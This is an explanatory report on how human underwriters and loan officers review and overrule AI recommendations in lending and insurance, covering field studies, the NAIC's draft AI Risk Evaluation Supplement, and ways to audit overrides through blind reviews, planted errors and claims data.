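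The study supports straight-through decisions for standard applications whose relevant facts fit on a form. It is weaker evidence of how such decisions affect applicants, because it measures the lender's profit and its data leave out applicants whom the model or a person wrongly refused. A borrower who repaid in full was worse off by $4.50 a month, though an insurer with filed rates couldn't raise prices as freely as the lender did.

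The loans also date from a fairly stable period. Khoei, who studies car lending, found that automated underwriting, judged by defaults, got substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the pandemic, especially for higher-risk borrowers. These borrowers' jobs and incomes were changing in ways that the models' historical data did not cover. An insurer's model can fall behind in the same way if, say, repair costs jump, and it will take years to catch up if claims take years to arrive.

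### A slider for credit scores

An experiment on trade credit, which lets business customers pay for goods after delivery, found more favourable results for discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores. Lenders on its platform decided each month how much credit to allow. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the score to reflect their own judgement.

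The slider led lenders to depart from the model's recommended credit line. Larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders followed these departures, according to Sutherland's (2021) summary of the results in *Technology is changing lending*. Either outcome alone would be weak evidence, because a supplier can reduce late payment by cutting everyone's credit and can sell more by extending it. The improvement in both suggests that lenders moved credit from customers who would have struggled to pay to customers who could use it.

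Lenders received the slider at random but chose how far to move it. Those who moved it furthest may have known their customers best, or their customers may have been recovering anyway. Comparing lenders with and without a slider therefore gives stronger evidence than comparing large and small adjustments. The score was only one input to every lender's decision, so lenders without a slider could presumably also depart from it, though less conveniently.

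People who deal with the same customers month after month can add useful information to a model's score. In insurance, an underwriter who has visited a factory or handled its renewals for ten years might do the same.

### Why discretion helped in one case and not in the other

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The car lender compared people with software, while Costello and colleagues compared software with more human input to software with less, so people who make worse decisions than a model could still improve the model's decisions.

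Suppose a model and an underwriter both estimate the expected claims on a policy. The model's estimates are typically off by €200 and the underwriter's by €300. The insurer combines them, with a weight w on the underwriter. If both are right on average, the size of the combined error follows from

error² = w² × 300² + (1 − w)² × 200² + 2w(1 − w) × ρ × 300 × 200

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes.

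| Weight on the underwriter | Error if mistakes are unrelated | Error if ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (model alone) | €200 | €200 |
| 0.3 | €166 | €213 |
| 0.5 | €180 | €231 |
| 1 (underwriter alone) | €300 | €300 |

If the model and the underwriter err for different reasons, giving the underwriter, the weaker judge, a weight of 0.3 cuts the error by a sixth. If they mostly make the same mistakes, perhaps because both read the same application form, giving the underwriter any weight makes the estimate worse. With these error sizes, the underwriter can improve the estimate only if the correlation between their errors is below two thirds.

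The car lender's experiment covered only the first and last rows of the table. A slider also allows the rows in between. Overruling a recommendation to decline is closer to the last row, because the underwriter's view entirely replaces the model's. This is a reason to let underwriters adjust a risk score in steps, with evidence for each step, before they reverse a decision outright.

How far the underwriter's mistakes overlap with the model's depends on what the underwriter knows. In the car lender's case, the outside information sometimes came from dealers, who told the underwriter things that would help the borrower get credit. Dealers want the sale, so this is closer to lobbying than to evidence. Brokers are in much the same position when they talk to insurance underwriters. A supplier's own record of a customer's orders and payments is more trustworthy.

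The incentives also differed. A supplier that extends too much credit loses its own money, though the employee who moves the slider may not lose any. The car lender's underwriters, by contrast, received part of their pay when the contract was signed.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied small-business lending at a Chinese company whose loan officers see an AI recommendation when they make decisions. The officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit in a standard data field, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. In their written comments, officers mentioned factors such as a firm's prospects, family support and the explanation for a lawsuit. An override file can record reasons like these, and a later reader can check them.

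According to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), people at the company decided alone from 2016 to 2020, software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since decided with AI advice. Simply comparing the three periods would confuse the effects of the method with those of the pandemic and the Chinese economy, so the differences among officers and among loans within the last period are more informative. The finding fits commercial insurance better than car loans, because a small firm's risk depends heavily on how its owners run it.

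### Reviewers and a biased model

Insurers and regulators also count on reviewers to notice when a model treats people unfairly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

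The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. Advice from the fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI advice as without it. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the centre that ran the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

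Following both systems equally often can reflect algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. A professional who took 60 percent of the advice from each, for example, would be accepting too much of the discriminatory advice and rejecting too much of the fair advice. The important result for oversight is that the professionals didn't distinguish the discriminatory system from the fair one.

Reviewers may have little chance to notice when a model treats groups differently. Suppose a tool recommends refusing 30 of every 100 foreign applicants and 20 of every 100 otherwise similar domestic ones, and each refusal cites a low income or a short employment record. No single file reveals the pattern. If reviewers reverse a fifth of the refusals in both groups, 24 of every 100 foreign applicants and 16 of every 100 domestic ones are still refused, so foreign applicants remain one and a half times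 as likely to be turned away. Finding the disparity requires comparing many files or running paired tests on the model, which an underwriter can't do while reviewing a single application.

This is the most useful recent evidence for European insurers, who must assign people to oversee high-risk tools for life and health insurance. The participants were professionals, and some judged loans. But none of the decisions involved insurance, and an underwriter who sees medical reports may have more information than a short profile provides.

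Instructions to reviewers seem to make some difference. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) interviews Tian Lu of Arizona State University about a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI advice critically instead of accepting it automatically. The article comes from Lu's own university, and according to the interview, pushing back helped only in some cases. An insurer could easily copy the idea by asking underwriters to name the weakest point in a recommendation before they accept it. Telling them to disagree more often would be a mistake if the tool is nearly always right.

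### MassMutual's mortality model

Life insurance has its own comparison between a model and underwriters, though it is now old. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019) describes a mortality model at MassMutual, a large American insurer, built from the records of nearly a million applicants over 15 years. Traditional underwriting relied on judgement and on points for separate risk factors, while the model combines the factors into a single life score. Measured by claims, the score outperformed traditional underwriting by 6 percent.

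The comparison tested how well two methods sort people by risk, and nobody in it overruled the score. It also leaves out anyone the underwriters had refused, because claims exist only for people the company insured. It therefore can't show how well the score would work for applicants like them.

MassMutual went on to use the score, which *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI* (2020) describes as the primary driver of risk assessment in the deployed system. According to its current description of underwriting practices, the company still uses both algorithmic and traditional underwriting. Some applicants who would otherwise qualify for the algorithmic method go through the traditional one because of their medical conditions, and all disability income insurance uses the traditional method. On a separate page about its AI systems, MassMutual states that human underwriters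 take part in the process that decides who qualifies for faster treatment.

MassMutual also warns customers that the two methods can put the same person in different risk classes, with different premiums. A decision record should therefore state which method set the price, so that an applicant who asks why the premium is high can be told whether it came from a point system or a life score. The division of work also means that the 2019 result cannot be updated simply by comparing claims under the two methods. If applicants with difficult medical histories go to human underwriters, their policies will probably produce more claims, and the difference would not measure the underwriters' quality.

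### Testing an explanation on actuaries

Reviewers can overrule a model sensibly only if they understand its reasons. Wu tested explanations on actuaries by adapting situation awareness, Mica Endsley's concept of how well people grasp what is going on around them. Its three levels are perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding what they mean together), and projection (predicting what will happen next). The framework compares a new kind of explanation with the one users would otherwise have, which is a fairer test than comparing it with no explanation.

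The young driver of the powerful car, who pays €960, shows why perception, comprehension and projection should be separated. An actuary who reads the Shapley split, €360 for age and €200 for the car, can name the two inputs, which is enough for perception. Comprehension also requires knowing that the price includes an extra charge for the combination, which the split doesn't show. An actuary who projects the same driver's price in an ordinary car by subtracting €200 would predict €760, but the model's price is €640.

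An insurer could put such questions to its own underwriters in an afternoon. Asking only whether they find an explanation clear would miss the error, since the actuary who answers €760 may well be satisfied with it. Even a perfect score would not show that underwriters make better decisions, because someone can understand exactly how a model reached its price and still overrule it for a bad reason. Actuaries are also unusually numerate. A chart that confuses them is likely to confuse a junior underwriter too, but their understanding it does not mean an applicant would.

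### Insurance overrides and later losses

No published field study appears to link underwriters' overrides of a model to later losses. The Pennsylvania figures on schedule rating come close, but they concern departures from a filed price, and no AI recommendation was involved.

The closest field study of insurance decisions is Rubinstein (2023), in *Behavioral Professionals*, which uses data from one of the largest providers of commercial motor insurance in Israel. The insurer barely adjusted premiums for the costs that a vehicle's age and claims history predicted, and it too often refused cover to customers it could have charged more. The study compares decisions with expected costs, and does not establish whether overruling a model made them better or worse. It does suggest reviewing refusals as well as accepted risks, because an unnecessary refusal never shows up as a loss. An insurer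 that checked only the claims on its overrides would miss the good risks its underwriters had refused.

The gap in research exists partly because studies of overrides need many policies. Suppose 10 percent of policies have a claim in a year when the underwriter follows the tool, and 12 percent when the underwriter accepts someone the tool would have declined. A researcher needs about 3,800 policies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If such overrides make up 5 percent of accepted applications, the insurer must write more than 75,000 policies. A large motor insurer can do that in months, but an insurer of factories may never write that many. The cost of claims varies more than their number, so a study of monetary losses would need even more policies.

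Even a large sample would mix up the effect of an override with differences between cases, because underwriters overrule the tool on unusual applications. An insurer could address this with a lottery like the car lender's. It could randomly accept one in ten of the small, low-limit applications that the tool would accept but an underwriter wants to decline, charge the filed price, and follow the claims. The insurer would lose a little money if its underwriters are right, but it would learn what those applicants cost to insure, which files on declined applicants can't show.

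## How American examiners will check human review

An insurer that lets underwriters overrule its software may soon have to show a state examiner that the underwriters' review works. State regulators, working through the NAIC, have drafted the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a common set of questions about insurers' use of AI. Examiners would use it alongside the handbooks they already follow when they inspect an insurer's finances or its treatment of customers.

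### From the Model Bulletin to version 7.0

The Supplement builds on the *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers*, which the NAIC adopted in December 2023. The bulletin describes the controls an insurer should have over its AI, including governance, risk management and oversight of vendors. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq. An insurer can document these controls without applying them to individual cases, so regulators also needed a way to test them.

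The early drafts were called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported that trade groups heavily criticized the project. In a joint letter, ACLI and seven other trade associations asked to comment on a third version before any state tried it.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began a pilot in March 2026. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). Regulators released version 5.0 for comment on 31 August and version 6.0 in October. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the working group then planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting.

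That meeting took place in Dallas from 14 to 17 November, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), which deals with insurers' investments. It is unclear whether the NAIC adopted the Supplement there. The August minutes of the NAIC committee overseeing the project describe adoption as a goal, and Legal 500's article, dated the day after the meeting ended, still describes it as a plan. Version 7.0 is therefore best treated as a draft. States can use its questions either way, as the pilot states did with earlier versions.

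### Four exhibits

The Supplement consists of four optional questionnaires, called exhibits. An examiner would normally start with Exhibit A and use the others only if the answers justify it.

| Exhibit | What the insurer provides in version 5.0 | Changes by version 7.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of AI systems and models in each part of the business, and a list of models | An insurer that already has an inventory can first ask whether it is enough |
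| B | Its AI controls, as a narrative or a checklist with document names and page numbers | The checklist no longer requires a detailed list of experts |
| C | Purpose, version, supplier, limitations and testing of each high-risk model | No separate question on AI agents |
| D | Sources and uses of 24 named types of data, such as aerial images and driving behaviour | Only data used in high-risk models |

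Version 5.0 divides AI into three types. Automation involves no human intervention, augmentation suggests an answer to a person who decides, and support provides information without suggesting a decision. Refusing Maple Street Market without human review would be automation, while Roy and Singh's recommendation-only tool would be augmentation. Insurers must count both automation and augmentation as having a direct impact on consumers, so adding an underwriter does not exempt a tool from examination.

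A support tool falls outside that count, although it can influence a decision just as strongly. If a program summarizes a restaurant's application and leaves out the menu that shows a full bar, the omission may lead the underwriter to accept the restaurant even though the program made no recommendation. An examiner checking human review should therefore also ask which summaries underwriters rely on.

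The insurer sets the criteria for a high-risk model. If it rates its underwriting assistant as a moderate risk, it does not list the assistant in Exhibit C or, under version 7.0, include the assistant's data in Exhibit D. The examiner can ask for the insurer's risk assessment and challenge the rating. That assessment should describe the risk before any controls, so an insurer should not call a tool safe merely because an underwriter reviews its recommendations.

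Regulators keep the answers confidential, as far as each state's law allows. The examination may improve how the insurer treats applicants in general, but a shopkeeper refused cover cannot use its findings to contest the refusal.

### Three questions about the reviewer

On human review, Exhibit B in version 5.0 asked only whether there was a "human in the loop" for systems that affect consumers. An insurer could truthfully answer yes even if an underwriter signed every refusal without reading it. Guidance in version 7.0 gives examiners three things to consider, which may be especially useful for AI agents that carry out a series of steps on their own.

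Examiners should check that reviewers can really change a decision or escalate it to someone with more authority. They should also look for records of actual overrides. An underwriter may have the power to overrule the tool on paper but not in practice. For example, a manager might require a two-page memo for each override but none for agreeing with the tool, or expect 60 decisions a day. Examiners should compare the written authority with workloads, approval steps and pay.

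The second consideration is whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate the tool's performance. The reviewer needs to understand the tool as well as underwriting. For example, an experienced motor underwriter who receives the courier firm's "3 major violations" needs to know that the software counts incidents without checking their dates. A short test that asks underwriters to predict how the tool would respond to a changed fact would be better evidence of this understanding than a training certificate, which shows only that they attended a course.

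Third, the examiner considers whether the design of the process supports effective oversight and whether the insurer can show that it works with measures such as override and escalation rates. Insurers will probably find this evidence easiest to produce because software can count overrides and escalations automatically.

### Documents behind the answers

Version 7.0 pairs questions with requests for supporting documents so that examiners can check what managers tell them. At the NAIC's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators that the answer he hears most consistently to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He had heard most of those answers in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

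Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to produce an example of a person challenging the result, changing it or stopping the process. This is a sensible minimum, but an insurer with 10,000 decisions can almost certainly find one good example. The examiner will learn much more by choosing files at random, from both the overrides and the cases where the underwriter agreed with the tool.

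For Maple Street Market, the examiner could request the original recommendation, Ortega's reason for overruling it, the floor plan and the rule that gave Ortega the authority to overrule it. The log should show that the floor plan arrived before the decision. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly recommends that organizations log what reviewers considered and what they did to challenge or override a decision, and test the process on a sample of decisions. It also warns that reviewers can introduce new errors.

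The Supplement does not specify how many files examiners should draw or how much evidence is enough. Several commenters proposed formal standards of evidence, but the working group rejected them and referred examiners to their existing handbooks. Examiners can therefore fit the work to the insurer, but two states could accept very different evidence for the same assertion by an insurer. The files American insurers keep for schedule rating are a useful model, because they already have to contain evidence for each departure from the filed price.

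### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations to accept or decline, and 40 are wrong. Two teams each review all 1,000 and overrule 50, an override rate of 5 percent.

| | Tool alone | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 35 | 5 |
| Needless overrides | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Original errors left | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 20 | 80 |
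| Accuracy | 96% | 98% | 92% |

The first team halves the number of wrong decisions and the second doubles it. If both teams escalate 30 cases, their escalation rates also match, and an examiner who sees only the two rates cannot tell the teams apart.

The table counts every needless override as an error, which is correct when the only choices are to accept or decline and one of them is right. The count is less accurate when an underwriter postpones a decision to ask for more information, because the applicant may still get the right answer later. But even if only 15 of the second team's 45 needless overrides led to errors, the team would end with 50 wrong decisions and an accuracy of 95 percent, still worse than the tool alone.

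Under the table's assumption, a team improves on the tool only if more than half of its overrides are right. The first team is right in 70 percent of its overrides and the second in 10 percent. Insurers should therefore report the accuracy of overrides next to the override rate.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. Suppose the second team's five corrections each prevented a loss of $10,000, and its 45 needless overrides each turned away a good applicant who would have brought in $500 of profit. The insurer gains $50,000 and loses $22,500, a net gain of $27,500. It has no financial reason to stop the team, although the team refused cover to 45 people who qualified for it. An examiner concerned with how insurers treat customers should ask for separate counts of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals.

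### Blind reviews, planted errors and time

The most direct way to measure the accuracy of overrides is a blind second review, in which another underwriter decides the case without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first underwriter's decision. If the tool also wrote the case summary, the second underwriter must work from the original documents, because a summary can lead the reader to the tool's recommendation. The file must include everything the first underwriter had. Without the floor plan Ortega had, a second reviewer would wrongly decline the grocery.

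Reviewing each team's 50 overrides would quickly show the difference between the two teams, since a perfect second reviewer would agree with 35 of the first team's and 5 of the second's. The insurer also has to check some of the 950 recommendations that each team followed, because these contain the errors that nobody caught, 5 for the first team and 35 for the second. A random sample of 100 of these recommendations from each team would contain, on average, about half an error for the first team and nearly four for the second.

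Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 5 percent of cases, they will disagree with about five correct decisions in that sample of 100, which is more than the number of real errors for either team. So someone else has to settle the disagreements. This method takes a lot of work, but 150 files per team is still far fewer than 1,000.

An insurer can more cheaply measure how well its underwriters catch errors by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong in with the ordinary ones and counting how many the underwriters correct. Kovrr, a vendor of risk software, calls this the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. The first team corrected 87.5 percent of the tool's errors and the second 12.5 percent, so if 20 similar errors were planted, the first team would probably catch about 17 or 18 and the second about 2 or 3.

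The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. Underwriters who notice a shop listed at 12 million square feet might still miss that the tool counted another shop's café as grocery space. The insurer should use fictional applicants or stop the cases before anyone receives a decision. A team that overruled every recommendation would catch all 20 planted errors, so the insurer also needs a blind review of overrides to find needless ones.

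Time spent on each case is weaker evidence, but the insurer can collect it for every file. An underwriter who confirms a refusal in 40 seconds has not read a 60-page medical history, though 40 seconds is enough to check that half of 12,000 is 6,000. The insurer should therefore compare the time with the length and difficulty of the file, and record which documents the underwriter opened. A long review time proves little, because the underwriter may have left the file open without reading it.

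Kovrr regards a very low override rate combined with a very short review time as the strongest available sign that a control has stopped working. It also considers automation bias visible when the override rate falls as reviewers get used to the tool. The second claim is too strong, because careful underwriters should also overrule the tool less often if a new version makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 40. Planting a few errors before and after the change would show whether the underwriters had become careless or the tool had improved.

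### Refused applicants leave no claims

Later losses seem to be a more objective test than a second underwriter's opinion, but the insurer can observe them for only one of the two kinds of override.

| Tool recommends | Underwriter decides | Override | Insurer sees later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | No | Yes |
| Accept | Decline | Yes | No |
| Decline | Accept | Yes | Yes |
| Decline | Decline | No | No |

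Suppose a large insurer's underwriters accept 3,000 applicants against the tool's advice and decline 2,000 whom the tool would have accepted. The 3,000 cost 58 cents in claims per dollar of premium, compared with 60 cents for the insurer's other policies, which suggests that the underwriters were right to accept them as a group. The insurer has no claims records for the 2,000 it declined, so it cannot tell whether they would have been excellent customers, costing 40 cents per dollar, or would have caused heavy losses at 90 cents.

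If an insurer judges underwriters by the claims on the policies they approve, they are safer declining doubtful applicants. An examiner who accepts low claims as proof of good review would reinforce the habit of declining them.

Claims from applicants accepted through overrides can also mislead. Underwriters often overrule a recommendation to decline because they have extra evidence, such as a floor plan or a new inspection report. If these applicants file few claims, that doesn't show the tool was wrong about the other applicants it recommended declining, for whom nobody found such evidence.

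Some refused applicants buy cover elsewhere, and another insurer's claims records could supply some of the missing data. But the price and terms may differ, and the records would still omit people whom nobody insures. For refusals, the insurer has to rely mainly on blind reviews and planted errors, which work without claims data, or insure a small random share of the applicants its underwriters want to decline. An examiner should at least ask for the number of overrides in each direction, because later claims can test only some of the decisions that a single override rate combines.

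### Disputes over version 7.0

Insurers have influenced the Supplement. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reports that Karin Gyger of the American Council of Life Insurers asked regulators to clarify that references to governance and risk assessment create no new requirements. Version 5.0 includes such a statement. At a December 2025 meeting, Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies asked for definitions of "support", "augment" and "automate" (NAIC, 2025). Version 5.0 defines all three.

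Consumer groups are less visible in the latest round of comments. Regulators received more than 20 letters on version 6.0, and Legal 500 names trade associations, vendors and governance consultants among the senders but no consumer groups.

One dispute concerns generalized linear models (GLMs), whose results anyone can recompute. Stephani raised the issue at the December meeting and noted that earlier drafts had excluded GLMs. Version 5.0 counted them separately and warned that they too can discriminate unfairly. Version 6.0 let regulators exempt them from Exhibits B to D. Version 7.0 lets regulators exclude them entirely, along with rule-based systems and fixed formulas, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. Insurers wanted this exclusion to be automatic, but regulators still decide whether to apply it.

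The regulators have the better argument. A rate filing explains a pricing formula, but it need not cover a rule that decides whom to insure. The grocery limit of 5,000 square feet is transparent, but the important question for Maple Street Market is whether underwriters correct the rule's mistakes. However, an examiner would gain little by asking an insurer to document a simple motor tariff that the state has already approved. Discretion lets examiners treat these cases differently, but it leaves insurers with some uncertainty.

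Another dispute concerns proxies, inputs that stand in for a characteristic such as race. Industry groups had opposed a question about testing for "proxy relationships", and version 7.0 no longer includes it. Version 5.0 doesn't include it either, so the working group apparently added it in version 6.0 and removed it a few weeks later. The insurers' concern is reasonable because many legitimate rating factors correlate with race or income, and correlation does not prove unfair discrimination.

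Deleting the question does not change the law on discrimination, and examiners can add their own questions. They can also use Exhibit D to check whether a high-risk model uses postcodes or neighbourhood demographics. Exhibit D shows which inputs might be proxies, but not whether the insurer tested them. Human review is unlikely to detect discrimination by proxy, since the pattern is not visible in any single file. New York's regulator already expects insurers to assess outside data for discrimination, under its 2024 letter, so at least some insurers will be able to tell examiners what they tested.

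Insurers also object to the definition of adverse consumer impact. In version 5.0, the similar term "Adverse Consumer Outcome" covered only decisions that harm a consumer and violate regulatory standards. Version 7.0 does not require a violation, so a lawful non-renewal or premium increase might count. On this reading, nearly every pricing model has an adverse impact on somebody, and insurers fear that regulators will treat ordinary pricing as suspect.

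The narrower definition would create a worse problem, because an insurer would have to conclude that its model breaks the law, which is the examiner's job to determine, before reporting that the model could have an adverse effect. The federal credit reporting law already defines a refusal or a higher charge as adverse without implying that it is illegal. Regulators could meet the insurers' concern by stating that an adverse impact is a reason to examine a model, not a finding against the company.

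The working group also kept questions in Exhibit B about how insurers discover AI that staff use without permission and how they decide when a general-purpose assistant has become high-risk. Industry groups complained that these questions could cover routine office software. But the questions matter a good deal for human review, because an underwriter might paste an application into a public chatbot, take its advice and overrule the insurer's own tool. The override would then appear in the file as the underwriter's judgement, and readers would not know that a second model had supplied the reason.
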